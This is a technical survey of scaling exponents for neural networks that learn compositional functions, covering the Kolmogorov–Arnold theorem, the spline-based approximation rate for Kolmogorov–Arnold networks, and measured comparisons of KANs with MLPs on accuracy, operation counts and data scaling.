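Convolutional networks have a similar structure built in, because each filter covers only a small patch of the layer below. Poggio and colleagues tested whether this matters more than weight sharing, which means using the same filters everywhere, by training convolutional networks with and without sharing on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both clearly beat fully connected networks, which suggests that small patches matter more than sharing. They trained each design at only one size, so the experiment gives no scaling exponents.

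### How common such functions are

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from components that each take at most a small, constant number of inputs, and the number of components grows no faster than a polynomial in d. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. The proof turns the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a few inputs.

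That covers nearly every function of practical interest, so the result can't explain why some of them scale faster than others. Logic gates also aren't smooth, so the theorem about n derivatives doesn't apply to them directly. Poggio handles this by fixing the precision in advance and letting the circuit grow as more digits are required. The network that imitates the circuit then grows only polynomially in the number of correct digits, which means its error falls faster with size than any power law. The power laws that researchers measure are much slower, so a bound of this kind is of little help in predicting them.

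### Three exponents for one function

In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) applied the idea to formulas from physics. A ReLU network fits linear pieces, so its RMSE should fall as N^(−2/d), where N is now the number of parameters. They proposed that if the network learns the structure of the formula, its error can fall faster, as N^(−2/d*), where d* is the largest number of inputs to any one operation in the formula. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 has three inputs, but a network can compute it by multiplying two numbers at a time, so d* is 2.

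Liu and colleagues write the same rule for polynomial pieces of degree k, which gives an exponent of (k + 1)/d*. They also note that a network can add numbers exactly, so it doesn't have to learn the additions in the four-input example. It only has to learn squares, sines and the exponential, which each have one input. The table gives the exponents for cubic pieces (k = 3).

| What limits the fit | Formula | RMSE exponent | Growth in parameters for a tenfold fall in RMSE |
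|---|---|---|---|
| Four input dimensions | (k + 1)/d | 1 | 10 times |
| Components with two inputs | (k + 1)/2 | 2 | 3.2 times |
| Components with one input | k + 1 | 4 | 1.8 times |

For MSE, all three exponents double. The 4/d in the top row is a different result from Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, which is for MSE with linear pieces. With a hundred inputs instead of four, the top exponent would drop to 0.04, while the other two would stay the same as long as the function still had components of the same kind. The middle row matches the theorem for binary trees at n = 4. The bottom row is the rate Liu and colleagues predict for KANs, although Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that MLPs can also have exponents that don't depend on the input dimension.

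All three exponents describe the error with the best possible parameters. Training may not find those parameters.

### What trained networks achieved

Michaud and colleagues trained MLPs on formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The data contained no noise, so only computer arithmetic limited precision, at a relative error of about 10^(−16). Their baseline was simplex interpolation, which connects the data points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and fits a linear function inside each. Its RMSE fell as N^(−2/d), as expected. The RMSE of ReLU networks with the same number of parameters usually fell close to N^(−2/d*) at first, with d* = 2, and the networks beat the baseline on many problems with three or more inputs.

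To test whether the structure of the formulas was responsible, the team built networks with a separate small MLP for each operation, connected as the formula prescribes. These scaled about as well as ordinary MLPs of the same depth and had slightly lower errors. This would be expected if ordinary MLPs find the structure by themselves, but similar slopes are only indirect evidence. In the comparison with simplex interpolation, the team increased data and parameters together, so those exponents don't reflect the effect of parameters alone.

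The early advantage often didn't last. Large ReLU networks scaled worse than the baseline even on problems with many inputs, and on problems with one or two inputs they did worse throughout. With one input, the problem must be in training, because m ReLU units can represent any piecewise linear function with m corners. Networks using tanh, a smooth nonlinear function, sometimes beat the best rate possible with linear pieces and sometimes fell short of it, and their errors didn't follow a clean power law.

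Liu and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind *Precision Machine Learning*, later summarised its findings as showing that MLPs have trouble reaching even an exponent of 1 and soon plateau. The original results are more mixed, since ReLU networks often scaled at about that rate before falling behind.

The most informative test used the formula x1y1 + x2y2 + x3y3. Four units with a smooth nonlinear activation function can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired, so twelve units are enough for the whole formula. High accuracy requires some weights to be extremely large and others extremely small, in a precise ratio. Training didn't find such weights. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew but stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the limit of computer arithmetic, although the best achievable error was already practically zero. A smooth scaling curve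 can therefore come from the difficulty of training, in which case its exponent isn't evidence about what the architecture can represent.

Better training helped most on functions with few inputs. Michaud and colleagues used BFGS, a method that accounts for the curvature of the loss, and then trained a second network on the errors of the first. On low-dimensional problems, this sometimes lowered the RMSE by eight orders of magnitude compared with Adam, a standard training method. On the six-input formula, it lowered the RMSE only from about 10^(−2) to 10^(−4). BFGS also needs too much computing power for large networks.

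### From representing to learning

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that approximation theorems of this kind guarantee nothing for a practical algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. In an experiment on a function with a single input, Mhaskar and colleagues considered their own trained networks almost certainly suboptimal.

There is a matching theorem for learning from data, due to Johannes Schmidt-Hieber. As *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) recounts it, the squared error can fall with the number of examples D as

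D^(−2β/(2β + t))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here t is the arity and β the smoothness of the hardest component, provided that none of the components is too rough. This is Havrilla and Liao's data exponent with arity in place of intrinsic dimension. For β = 4 and a hundred inputs, components with two inputs raise the exponent from 0.07 to 0.8. But the theorem assumes a procedure that comes close to the best possible fit to the training data, and it does not establish that gradient-based training discovers an unknown structure.

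A general guarantee of that kind probably doesn't exist. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples every function that a small circuit can compute, according to a 1986 result cited by Danhofer and colleagues. All of those functions are compositionally sparse, so no such algorithm can learn every compositionally sparse function either.

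Some narrower classes are learnable. Danhofer and colleagues give the example of staircase functions, in which gradient descent can learn simple terms first and build on them to learn more complicated ones. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) finds that multi-layer methods can also reduce the data needed for certain polynomials of polynomials, although part of the analysis depends on an unproved conjecture. Learning is easier still when the training data include the intermediate results. In the four-input example, the data would include the values of the two sines as well as f, which splits the task into three separate problems with two inputs each.

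## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the predicted exponent of four

In the four-input example, every component except addition takes a single input, so the predicted exponent is k + 1 rather than (k + 1)/2. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, from 1957, shows that every continuous function has a form like this. The one-variable functions in that form are often not smooth. If they were always smooth, a network could learn any continuous function by fitting curves, and the curse of dimensionality would never arise. The exponent predicted for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) therefore depends on which functions they have to learn.

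### The theorem

Let f be a continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Then there are continuous one-variable functions g_q and ψ_qp such that

f(x1, …, xd) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_p ψ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to d and q from 0 to 2d. The inner functions ψ transform each input separately. Adding up the results gives 2d + 1 sums, each sum goes through its own outer function g, and a final addition gives f. The formula has (2d + 1)(d + 1) one-variable functions, which makes 15 for two inputs and 20,301 for a hundred. A familiar case of the same idea, which Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, use as an illustration, is xy = exp(log x + log y) for positive numbers.

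The inner functions are the same for every f with d inputs, so only the outer functions depend on f. Later versions of the theorem need just one outer function, so a single function of one variable determines f, however many inputs f has.

*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) explains how this is possible with a simpler construction that interleaves digits. For x1 = 0.17 and x2 = 0.35, the inner functions space out the digits with zeros to give 0.1070 and 0.0305, which sum to 0.1375. The outer function recovers both inputs from the digits of the sum and returns f(x1, x2).

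But this outer function is extremely irregular, even when f is as smooth as f = x2. If the sum is just below 0.5, its digits are 0.4999…, so x2 is 0.999…. If the sum is exactly 0.5, x2 is 0. The outer function therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5, and it has smaller jumps in every interval.

Kolmogorov's formula needs 2d + 1 terms because its functions are continuous. Each inner sum divides the input space into small boxes with thin gaps between them and is useful only inside the boxes. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) describes the gaps as staggered. Each of a point's d coordinates can fall into a gap in at most one division, so the point lies in a box in at least d + 1 of the 2d + 1 divisions.

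### The irregularity objection

In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could help explain multilayer neural networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) disagreed in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. According to Kurkova's summary, they objected that the inner functions are highly irregular and that the outer functions depend on f in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable parameters can capture.

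Poggio and Girosi set out the argument at greater length in the same year. A network has to tolerate noise and predict outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on. Both require that a small change in the input usually makes only a small change in the output. The outer function also takes at least as many bits to describe as f, so replacing f by a function of one variable doesn't make the problem any simpler.

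Choosing different one-variable functions cannot solve this in general. Poggio and Girosi cite a 1954 theorem by Anatoli Vitushkin, which implies that some two-variable functions with r continuous derivatives are not compositions of addition and one-variable functions that also have r continuous derivatives. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that smooth inner functions are incompatible with an exact representation of every continuous function.

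Vitushkin proved a more general result. He measured the simplicity of a class of functions by its smoothness divided by its number of variables, and showed that functions with a given ratio cannot all be compositions of functions with a higher one. The ratio is 4 for functions of one variable with four derivatives and 0.04 for functions of 100 variables with four derivatives, so composing smooth one-variable functions cannot produce every smooth function of 100 variables. These ratios are also the scaling exponents that cubic pieces give in one dimension and in 100 dimensions.

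Schmidt-Hieber changed the interleaving so that the jumps fall into gaps where the outer function needs no values. The outer function then inherits some smoothness from f, but less as d grows. If f has a bounded slope, halving the bound on how much the outer function can change requires input steps 3^d times smaller, which is a factor of about 5 × 10^47 for 100 inputs. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that approximating the outer function takes about as many parameters as approximating f directly, so the reduction to one variable saves essentially no parameters.

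Kurkova defended the theorem by giving up exactness. Irregular functions are mostly limits of smooth ones, and Kolmogorov's inner functions are limits of staircases with ever smaller steps. A network that only has to approximate f can use a staircase with finitely many steps, which ordinary units can imitate. This answers both reservations, but the network is still huge. By Schmidt-Hieber's count, her construction needs more than m^(d+4) weights to approximate a function with a bounded slope to within about 1/m, whereas standard methods need about m^d. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) also constructs approximations, using functions with two continuous derivatives.

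### More layers and friendlier functions

Liu and colleagues accept that the one-variable functions in the original formula can be fractal and impossible to learn in practice, so they drop the restriction to two layers and 2d + 1 middle nodes. This can help because a function with no smooth two-layer representation may have a smooth representation with three layers.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a close variant of the four-input formula, which has a smooth representation in three layers. They trained a three-layer KAN and a two-layer KAN on 3,000 examples, giving the two-layer network nine middle nodes, the number in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. The three-layer network learned smooth curves, while the two-layer network learned rapidly oscillating ones on some connections. The two-layer network also had a higher error and began to overfit when its splines became fine.

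Extra layers can't give every function a smooth representation, because Vitushkin's theorem applies to compositions of any finite depth. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, so these functions may well have smooth representations. They compare this approach to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

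The prediction depends mainly on this assumption, which the paper supports with examples rather than a proof. The published version calls the assumption strong and warns against expecting the resulting scaling law to apply to all of machine learning. Slides on a follow-up paper, *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* by Wang, Siegel and colleagues, cite an informal result that functions with a smooth KAN form are dense, meaning that some such function lies as close as desired to any continuous function. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because polynomials are also dense. Density alone gives no scaling rate, since getting closer to a difficult function may take ever more nodes or ever steeper curves.

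### What a KAN layer computes

Where an MLP has a weight on each connection, a KAN has a learned function of one variable, and its nodes only add. A layer with n inputs and m outputs is thus a matrix of n × m functions φ_ji, and its j-th output is

y_j = Σ_i φ_ji(x_i)

Stacking such layers gives a deep KAN. Liu and colleagues describe the shape of a KAN by listing the number of nodes at each level, starting with the inputs. The original theorem corresponds to the shape [d, 2d + 1, 1].

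For example, a KAN of shape [2, 2, 1] can multiply x and y using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One middle node receives x and y unchanged and adds them. The other receives x² and y² and adds those. The output node then adds ½(x + y)² and −½(x² + y²) to get xy. The network needs six one-variable functions for this, each a straight line or a parabola.

Each learned function has the form

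φ(x) = w_b·x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s·Σ_i c_i·B_i(x)

The sum on the right is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The range of x is divided into G intervals, where G is the grid size, and the curve is a polynomial of degree k on each. Liu and colleagues usually use cubic splines (k = 3). The G + k functions B_i are fixed bumps, each covering at most k + 1 neighbouring intervals. Training adjusts their heights c_i. Each height affects the curve only near its bump, so training can correct errors locally.

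The term with w_b is a fixed base function, SiLU, which is a smoothed version of the ReLU. Training starts with a spline close to zero, so the base function initially supplies most of the output. Without a base function, stacked splines behave locally like polynomials of very high degree, which have bad numerical properties. On a two-input formula, Liu and colleagues found that networks with a base function had the right representation by step 10 of training, while those without one did not yet have it.

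A spline also needs a bounded range, but the values inside a network drift during training, so the grid stretches to cover them. If a grid of five intervals stretches from between −1 and 1 to between −3 and 3, its spacing grows from 0.4 to 1.2.

### The price in parameters

Let W be the width, meaning the number of nodes in each layer, and L the number of layers. An MLP has about W²L weights. A KAN has W²L functions with G + k coefficients each, so its parameter count is roughly W²LG. (Liu and colleagues write N for the width, but N is the total number of parameters here.)

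A KAN with three layers of ten nodes, using cubic splines on ten intervals, has about 3,900 parameters. An MLP with the same number of layers and nodes has 300, and would need 36 nodes per layer to match the KAN's parameter count. A KAN therefore uses fewer parameters than an MLP only if it needs far fewer nodes, and Liu and colleagues report that it usually does.

An exponent for parameters also doesn't translate directly into savings in training time. In the KAN implementation, the number of operations per example grows as 2^k·W²LG. The factor 2^k, which is 8 for cubic splines, comes from the recursive procedure that evaluates the splines.

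### The approximation theorem

The prediction of a faster rate comes from a theorem about splines. Suppose that f is exactly equal to some KAN whose one-variable functions all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then, for every grid size G, there are splines of degree k that give a KAN of the same shape whose error is at most

C·G^(−(k+1))

everywhere in the input space. The constant C does not depend on G. Since the RMSE can't exceed the largest error, the same bound holds for the RMSE.

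The exponent of four comes from fitting a curve in one dimension. On an interval of width 1/G, a cubic can match a function's value and first three derivatives at one point. The remaining error is proportional to the fourth power of the distance from that point, so it is at most proportional to G^(−4). Doubling the number of intervals divides this bound by 16.

To extend this to a whole network, the proof replaces one layer at a time. Take three layers F1, F2 and F3, with F1 nearest the inputs, and call their spline versions S1, S2 and S3. Going from the top down, the total error is a sum of three differences:

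F3F2F1 − S3S2S1 = (F3F2F1 − S3F2F1) + (S3F2F1 − S3S2F1) + (S3S2F1 − S3S2S1)

The two terms in each bracket differ in only one layer. In the middle bracket, for example, F2 and S2 receive the same inputs from F1, so their outputs differ by at most a constant times G^(−(k+1)). S3 can then enlarge this difference only by a factor that depends on its slopes. These slopes stay bounded as the grid gets finer because they approach the slopes of the original functions. Each bracket is therefore at most a constant times G^(−(k+1)), and so is their sum.

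Mhaskar and colleagues' proof for binary trees works much the same way, but each component takes two inputs. Dividing each axis into G intervals then produces G² cells instead of G, which halves the exponent.

In a KAN of fixed shape, the number of parameters N grows in proportion to G, so the RMSE falls as N^(−(k+1)). Cubic splines give an exponent of 4, regardless of how many inputs f has. Splines of higher degree should give even larger exponents if f is smooth enough, but Liu and colleagues warn that they may oscillate too much to train well.

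### Where the input dimension goes

C can still depend on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues originally left this dependence for future work, but in the published version they add that C depends only on the width, the depth, the degree k and the largest size of the one-variable functions and their derivatives. The width includes the input layer, so it is at least the number of inputs.

The proof indicates how large the effect could be. Errors can grow from layer to layer, as in Poggio's bound for chains of functions, and a KAN node also adds up the errors from its W inputs. An error can therefore grow by a factor of up to (W·K)^(L−1) over L − 1 further layers if no function has a slope above K. This factor grows as a power of the width at a fixed depth, but it can grow much faster if functions with more inputs also need more layers. These are worst cases, because real errors partly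 cancel.

Wang and colleagues summarise the rate in their slides as a polynomial in the number of inputs multiplied by N^(−(k+1)). A polynomial factor is manageable at such a high exponent. If the factor were d^4 for d inputs, going from one input to a hundred would multiply the error by 100 million, but using 100 times as many parameters would offset this.

### Refining a fixed shape

The theorem applies when the grid gets finer while the number of nodes and layers stays fixed, not when a KAN grows wider or deeper. Doubling the width of a network that can already represent f quadruples the number of parameters without lowering the bound. For the same number of parameters, the wider network has a quarter as many intervals per function, which makes G^(−4) 256 times as large.

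The predicted exponent of 4 describes how error falls as the grids of a KAN with a fixed shape are made finer. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues measured what happens when transformers gain width and layers, so their exponents describe a different kind of growth. The theorem doesn't apply if the KAN has too few nodes or layers to represent f with smooth functions, and finer grids may then only bring the error down to a floor.

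Liu and colleagues use the fixed shape to avoid training each size from scratch, a technique they call grid extension. They train a KAN with a coarse grid, give every spline a finer grid, choose the new coefficients by least squares so that each new curve is as close as possible to the old one, and then continue training. An MLP has no comparable way to refine its existing functions, and researchers usually train MLPs of different sizes separately.

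Starting with a fine grid works less well than refining a coarse one in stages. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN for 200 steps on a grid of 20 intervals, and it got stuck at a poor solution. Another KAN, trained for 50 steps each at 3, 5, 10 and 20 intervals, did not.

Finer grids also need more data. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] on 1,000 examples of

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

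The larger KAN has 15 one-variable functions and therefore about 15G parameters, where G is the number of grid intervals. Its training error dropped sharply with each finer grid until the finest, with 1,000 points, where training failed. The error on new examples began to rise after about 50 intervals, earlier than the expected turning point near 67, where the network has as many parameters as there are training examples. A KAN of shape [2, 1, 1], which is just large enough for this formula, has only three functions. It could use finer grids before overfitting and reached a lower error.

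The exponent of 4 therefore depends on having plenty of data as well as the right network shape. Even in the smaller network, the RMSE fell only roughly as G^(−3) because a few points had much larger errors than the rest. The median error came closer to G^(−4).

### A function of a hundred variables

The effect of the exponent is largest when there are many inputs. One of Liu and colleagues' test functions is

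f = exp( (1/100)·Σ_i sin²(πx_i/2) )

where i runs from 1 to 100. A KAN of shape [100, 1, 1] can represent it exactly. A hundred functions compute the squared sines, the middle node adds them up, and one more function applies the exponential. With ten intervals per function and cubic splines, the network has about 1,300 parameters.

For this function, Liu and colleagues compare the theoretical exponent of 4 from their own theorem with the exponent for fitting cubic pieces directly in the 100-dimensional input space, which is (k + 1)/d, or 4/100. Reducing RMSE tenfold takes 1.8 times as many parameters at an exponent of 4 and 10^25 times as many at 4/100.

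| Rate | RMSE exponent | Growth in parameters for a tenfold fall | Parameters needed, starting from 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splines in the correct KAN | 4 | 1.8 times | about 2,300 |
| Cubic pieces in 100 dimensions | 0.04 | 10^25 times | about 10^28 |

The lower rate applies to methods that ignore the structure of f, which an MLP does not necessarily do. The MLPs that Sharma and Kaplan trained on a sum of three teachers scaled much better than expected for a task with nine inputs. If a ReLU network learned to represent f as a function of a sum, the rule that Michaud and colleagues proposed would give an exponent of 2, because the network is piecewise linear and each component it has to learn takes one input. A tenfold fall in error would then take 3.2 times as many parameters. Most of the gap in the table would therefore disappear if both networks used the structure of f.

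Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that KANs, unlike MLPs, exploit "the intrinsically low-dimensional representation of the function". They base this on a comparison with the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Their own theorem gives a rate, which the universal approximation theorem does not. But the comparison changes the class of functions as well as the network, because the KAN theorem covers only functions with a smooth KAN form.

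KANs also face the curse of dimensionality on broader classes of functions. *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the original KAN paper, derives a rate for functions with s derivatives and no assumed compositional structure. When layers are added at a fixed width and a fixed grid size of 2, the error falls as N^(−2s/d). With four derivatives and 100 inputs, the exponent is 0.08, and a tenfold fall in error takes about 3 trillion times as many parameters. The paper notes that even this rate is not achievable in practice, because it needs parameters of unlimited precision. Classical approximation methods reach N^(−s/d), which again gives an exponent of 0.04 in this example.

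## Measured comparisons of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and MLPs

The predicted exponent of 4 applies to KANs that have the right shape for their target. Liu and colleagues therefore began with five formulas for which they knew a suitable shape:

- J0(20x), an oscillating function of one input, known as a Bessel function
- exp(sin(πx) + y²)
- xy
- a formula with four inputs, exp(½·(sin(π(x1² + x2²)) + sin(π(x3² + x4²))))
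- the formula with a hundred inputs, which takes the exponential of an average of squared sines

Each KAN was trained for 1,800 steps with LBFGS, a version of the BFGS optimizer that uses less memory. The grid was made finer every 200 steps, going from 3 intervals to 1,000. The baselines were MLPs of several widths and depths, also trained for 1,800 steps with LBFGS.

The KANs' errors fell almost as fast as N^(−4). The MLPs' errors fell more slowly and soon levelled off. The gap was especially large for the formula with a hundred inputs. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), however, the KANs' RMSE fell only as about G^(−3), and the larger KAN began to overfit at about 50 intervals.

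Liu and colleagues also report that the MLPs struggled to match N^(−4/d), the rate for cubic pieces in d dimensions. This is a demanding standard when there are few inputs. With two inputs, the exponent is 2, whereas the linear pieces of a ReLU network give only 1. Liu and colleagues also used basic training and left more advanced methods, such as training a second network on the errors of the first, for later work.

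### When the right shape is unknown

Usually nobody knows which KAN shape suits a problem, or whether a smooth KAN form exists. To test KANs under these conditions, Liu and colleagues fitted 15 two-input special functions from mathematics and physics. They trained KANs 5 nodes wide and 2 to 6 layers deep, and pruned some of them by removing nodes that contributed little. They compared these with MLPs that had the same range of depths and were 5 or 100 nodes wide.

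The best KAN had a lower RMSE than the MLP on all 15 functions, by factors ranging from 1.2 to 330, with a median of about 5.5. The KANs also had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters.

The results were much closer on 27 formulas from the Feynman lectures. One can work out a KAN shape for these formulas by hand, though not necessarily the best one. Unpruned KANs had a lower error than MLPs on 13 formulas and a higher error on 14. Both kinds of network were five nodes wide, so a KAN with a fine grid had far more parameters. Liu and colleagues suspect that these formulas are too simple for KANs to show an advantage, because most of them change smoothly or in one direction, while special functions often oscillate.

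Pruning often produced smaller KANs than the ones designed by hand. For the formula for adding velocities in special relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the hand-built KAN had five layers and the pruned one had two. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Pruning a KAN can therefore sometimes reveal a compact smooth form that its designers missed.

Liu and colleagues also solved a Poisson equation, a standard differential equation in physics, by training networks to satisfy it at sampled points. A KAN with about 100 parameters reached an MSE of 10^(−7), compared with 10^(−5) for an MLP with about 10,000. The KANs' error also fell faster as the networks grew. Liu and colleagues caution that the true solution was a short formula made of sines and squares, which may have given KANs an unfair advantage.

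### Parameters, operations and seconds

All these comparisons are by parameter count, but KANs are slower to train than MLPs with the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues report that their KANs usually took about ten times as long. They see this as an engineering problem and recommend MLPs to anyone who needs fast training.

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, derived formulas for the number of operations. With cubic splines on G intervals, each connection in a KAN has G + 6 parameters and needs about 29G + 117 operations per example. With ten intervals, that is about 407 operations for 16 parameters, or 25 per parameter. An MLP needs about 2 per parameter, so a KAN needs roughly 13 times as many operations as an MLP with the same number of parameters. The ratio stays between 11 and 15 for grids of 3 to 1,000 intervals.

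Since the ratio is nearly constant, counting operations per example instead of parameters shifts a KAN's scaling line without changing its slope. The steeper the slope, the more this shift raises the KAN's error. With the same number of operations as an MLP, a KAN can have only a thirteenth as many parameters. At an exponent of 4, its RMSE is then nearly 30,000 times as high as it would be with as many parameters as the MLP. A KAN with a better exponent would eventually overtake the MLP, but possibly only at errors far smaller than a task requires.

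Operation counts also don't reflect how efficiently hardware runs the operations. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. In a KAN, every connection has its own function, and the standard way to evaluate a B-spline (the kind of spline Liu and colleagues use) is recursive, which doesn't suit GPUs well.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Yu and colleagues then compared the two architectures on 28 tasks, matching them by number of parameters or by operations per example. The KANs had hidden layers of 2 to 16 nodes and grids of 3 to 20 intervals, and the MLPs had hidden layers of up to 1,024 nodes.

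| Task | Datasets | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP better on 6 | MLP better on 6 |
| Image classification | 8 | MLP better on all | MLP better on all |
| Audio classification | 2 | MLP better on both | MLP better on both |
| Text classification | 2 | one each | MLP better on one, slightly ahead on the other |
| Fitting special functions | 8 | KAN better on 7 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

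The last row is the most relevant because Yu and colleagues took its functions from the original KAN paper. The KANs kept their advantage at equal parameter counts but lost most of it at equal operation counts.

This doesn't refute the faster exponent, because Yu and colleagues compared accuracy at particular sizes and did not estimate slopes. Their grids stopped at 20 intervals, whereas Liu and colleagues used up to 200 on the same functions, and a steeper slope helps most with the finest grids. They also trained with Adam, which is less suited to very high precision than LBFGS. When they repeated the comparison with LBFGS on four datasets, the same architecture won on each, but none of the four was a special function.

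Yu and colleagues also tested whether the KAN's advantage came from learning its activation functions or from having a separate one on every connection. When they gave MLPs B-spline activation functions, the MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight special functions. Splines also let MLPs catch up with KANs on two general datasets, but hardly helped on images. It made little difference whether every connection had its own spline.

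This fits the theory, in which the exponent of 4 depends on the splines. An MLP with spline activations could therefore reach the same exponent on a formula like exp(sin(πx) + y²) without a function on every connection.

### Mixed results on scientific problems

KANs seemed promising for differential equations after the Poisson test. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reports that Shukla and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024 and found that KANs could be unstable and were very sensitive to the grid size and the degree of the splines. They also found that MLPs with suitable activation functions were often more reliable and needed less computation.

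Both of these 2024 comparisons tested early KANs, and later work has not settled the matter. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports that even comparisons designed to be fair often contradict each other. One reason is that the best kind of one-variable function, such as a spline, a Gaussian bump or a wave, varies from one equation to another.

Depth and size also affect the comparison. *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) reports an advantage for KANs in shallow networks. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but it was much larger and slower to train. When the researchers shrank the MLP to a similar number of parameters, it typically did slightly worse than the KAN. On tabular data, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*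 (2026) found higher accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 datasets, almost the reverse of Yu and colleagues' result, though this count doesn't reflect the resources needed for the extra accuracy.

The choice of baseline can also decide the result. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), networks had to find the lowest-energy form of a Skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10^(−4) lower than that of an MLP with tanh units and default settings. Against an MLP with a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was less than 10^(−4), and which network did better depended on whether the researchers measured training in passes through the data or in seconds. They still recommend KANs as the safer default on this problem.

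In that study, KANs used their parameters more efficiently than MLPs only between about 400 and 10,000 parameters. If KANs had a lasting advantage in the scaling exponent, their lead should have grown with network size. The lead may have ended because of training difficulties or limited numerical precision, but either would also limit the range of sizes over which the steeper slope is useful in practice.

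KANs can keep their advantage against stronger baselines. *Singularity Formation* (2026) compares KANs with MLPs that receive the inputs as many random sine and cosine waves, which helps them fit fine detail. Some of the MLPs were √10 times as wide as the KAN, giving them about as many parameters as a KAN with ten intervals per function. The KAN still reconstructed the signal more accurately. Using 100 intervals in its first layer improved accuracy further and added little training time.

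### Faster variants

Much of the later work on KANs replaces the original splines with functions that are quicker to compute. FastKAN uses Gaussian bumps, and other variants use polynomials or waves. A GPU can compute these directly, without the recursive procedure used for splines. But Gaussian bumps and polynomials are nonzero almost everywhere, so every coefficient affects every output, whereas only a few spline coefficients matter at any given point.

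In *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025) evaluate a piecewise linear function by finding the interval that contains the input, looking up the values at its two ends and interpolating between them. This takes the same number of operations with 10 intervals as with 1,000, so the amount of computation needed to run the network does not grow with the number of parameters per function.

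lmKAN uses learned functions of two variables instead of one. On a grid with G intervals per variable, each function has (G + 1)² parameters, but evaluating it takes only four multiplications and additions. However fine the grid, an lmKAN layer needs about twice as many operations as an MLP layer with the same number of inputs and outputs. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, the lmKAN layer was about eight times slower than the MLP layer because its lookups access memory in a less orderly way. With 20 intervals, the lmKAN layer had about 220 times as many parameters as the MLP layer.

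Pozdnyakov and Schwaller compared lmKANs with MLPs of the same accuracy. The lmKANs needed up to 6 times fewer operations and ran up to 1.8 times faster when imitating a large random network with 32 inputs. They needed dozens of times fewer operations and ran more than 10 times faster when predicting the energy of distorted methane molecules. In convolutional networks for images, they needed 1.6 to 2.1 times fewer operations. The MLP baselines were well trained, since halving their training steps made almost no difference in the test with the random network.

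These savings apply only to running a trained network, but they are still the best evidence that a KAN variant can beat MLPs on tasks with no known smooth formula. For the random network, the saving in operations was greatest at the largest sizes, as one would expect from a better exponent. However, Pozdnyakov and Schwaller report savings at matched accuracy, not estimates of the exponent.

Another of their results counts against the predicted exponent. They expected the error to keep falling as the grid became finer, but in the task with the random network, it was lowest at 12 intervals and rose beyond that. Overfitting can't explain the rise, because they generated new training data at every step. They suspect that very fine grids are hard to train. FastKAN had the same problem to a greater degree. The theorem guarantees that good splines exist on a fine grid, but training evidently did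 not find them here.

### Scaling with the amount of data

The original KAN experiments varied the number of parameters. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Čadež, Lee and Kim, 2026) instead varied the amount of training data, from 10 to 60,000 images. It tested three KAN variants on classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). BSRBF-KAN combines splines with Gaussian-like bumps, Faster-KAN uses only local bumps, and Gottlieb-KAN uses polynomials.

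On both collections, the loss went through three stages as the data grew. With very little data, it stayed near 2.30, the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Then it fell as a power law with an exponent between 0.4 and 1.5, and finally as a slower one with an exponent between 0.06 and 0.6. This pattern is called a broken power law.

For the smallest BSRBF-KAN on MNIST, with four hidden nodes, the data-scaling exponent fell from 0.50 to 0.11 at about 9,300 images. Halving the loss takes 4 times as much data in the middle stage, before this break, and about 550 times as much after it. A forecast based on the middle stage would have been far too optimistic.

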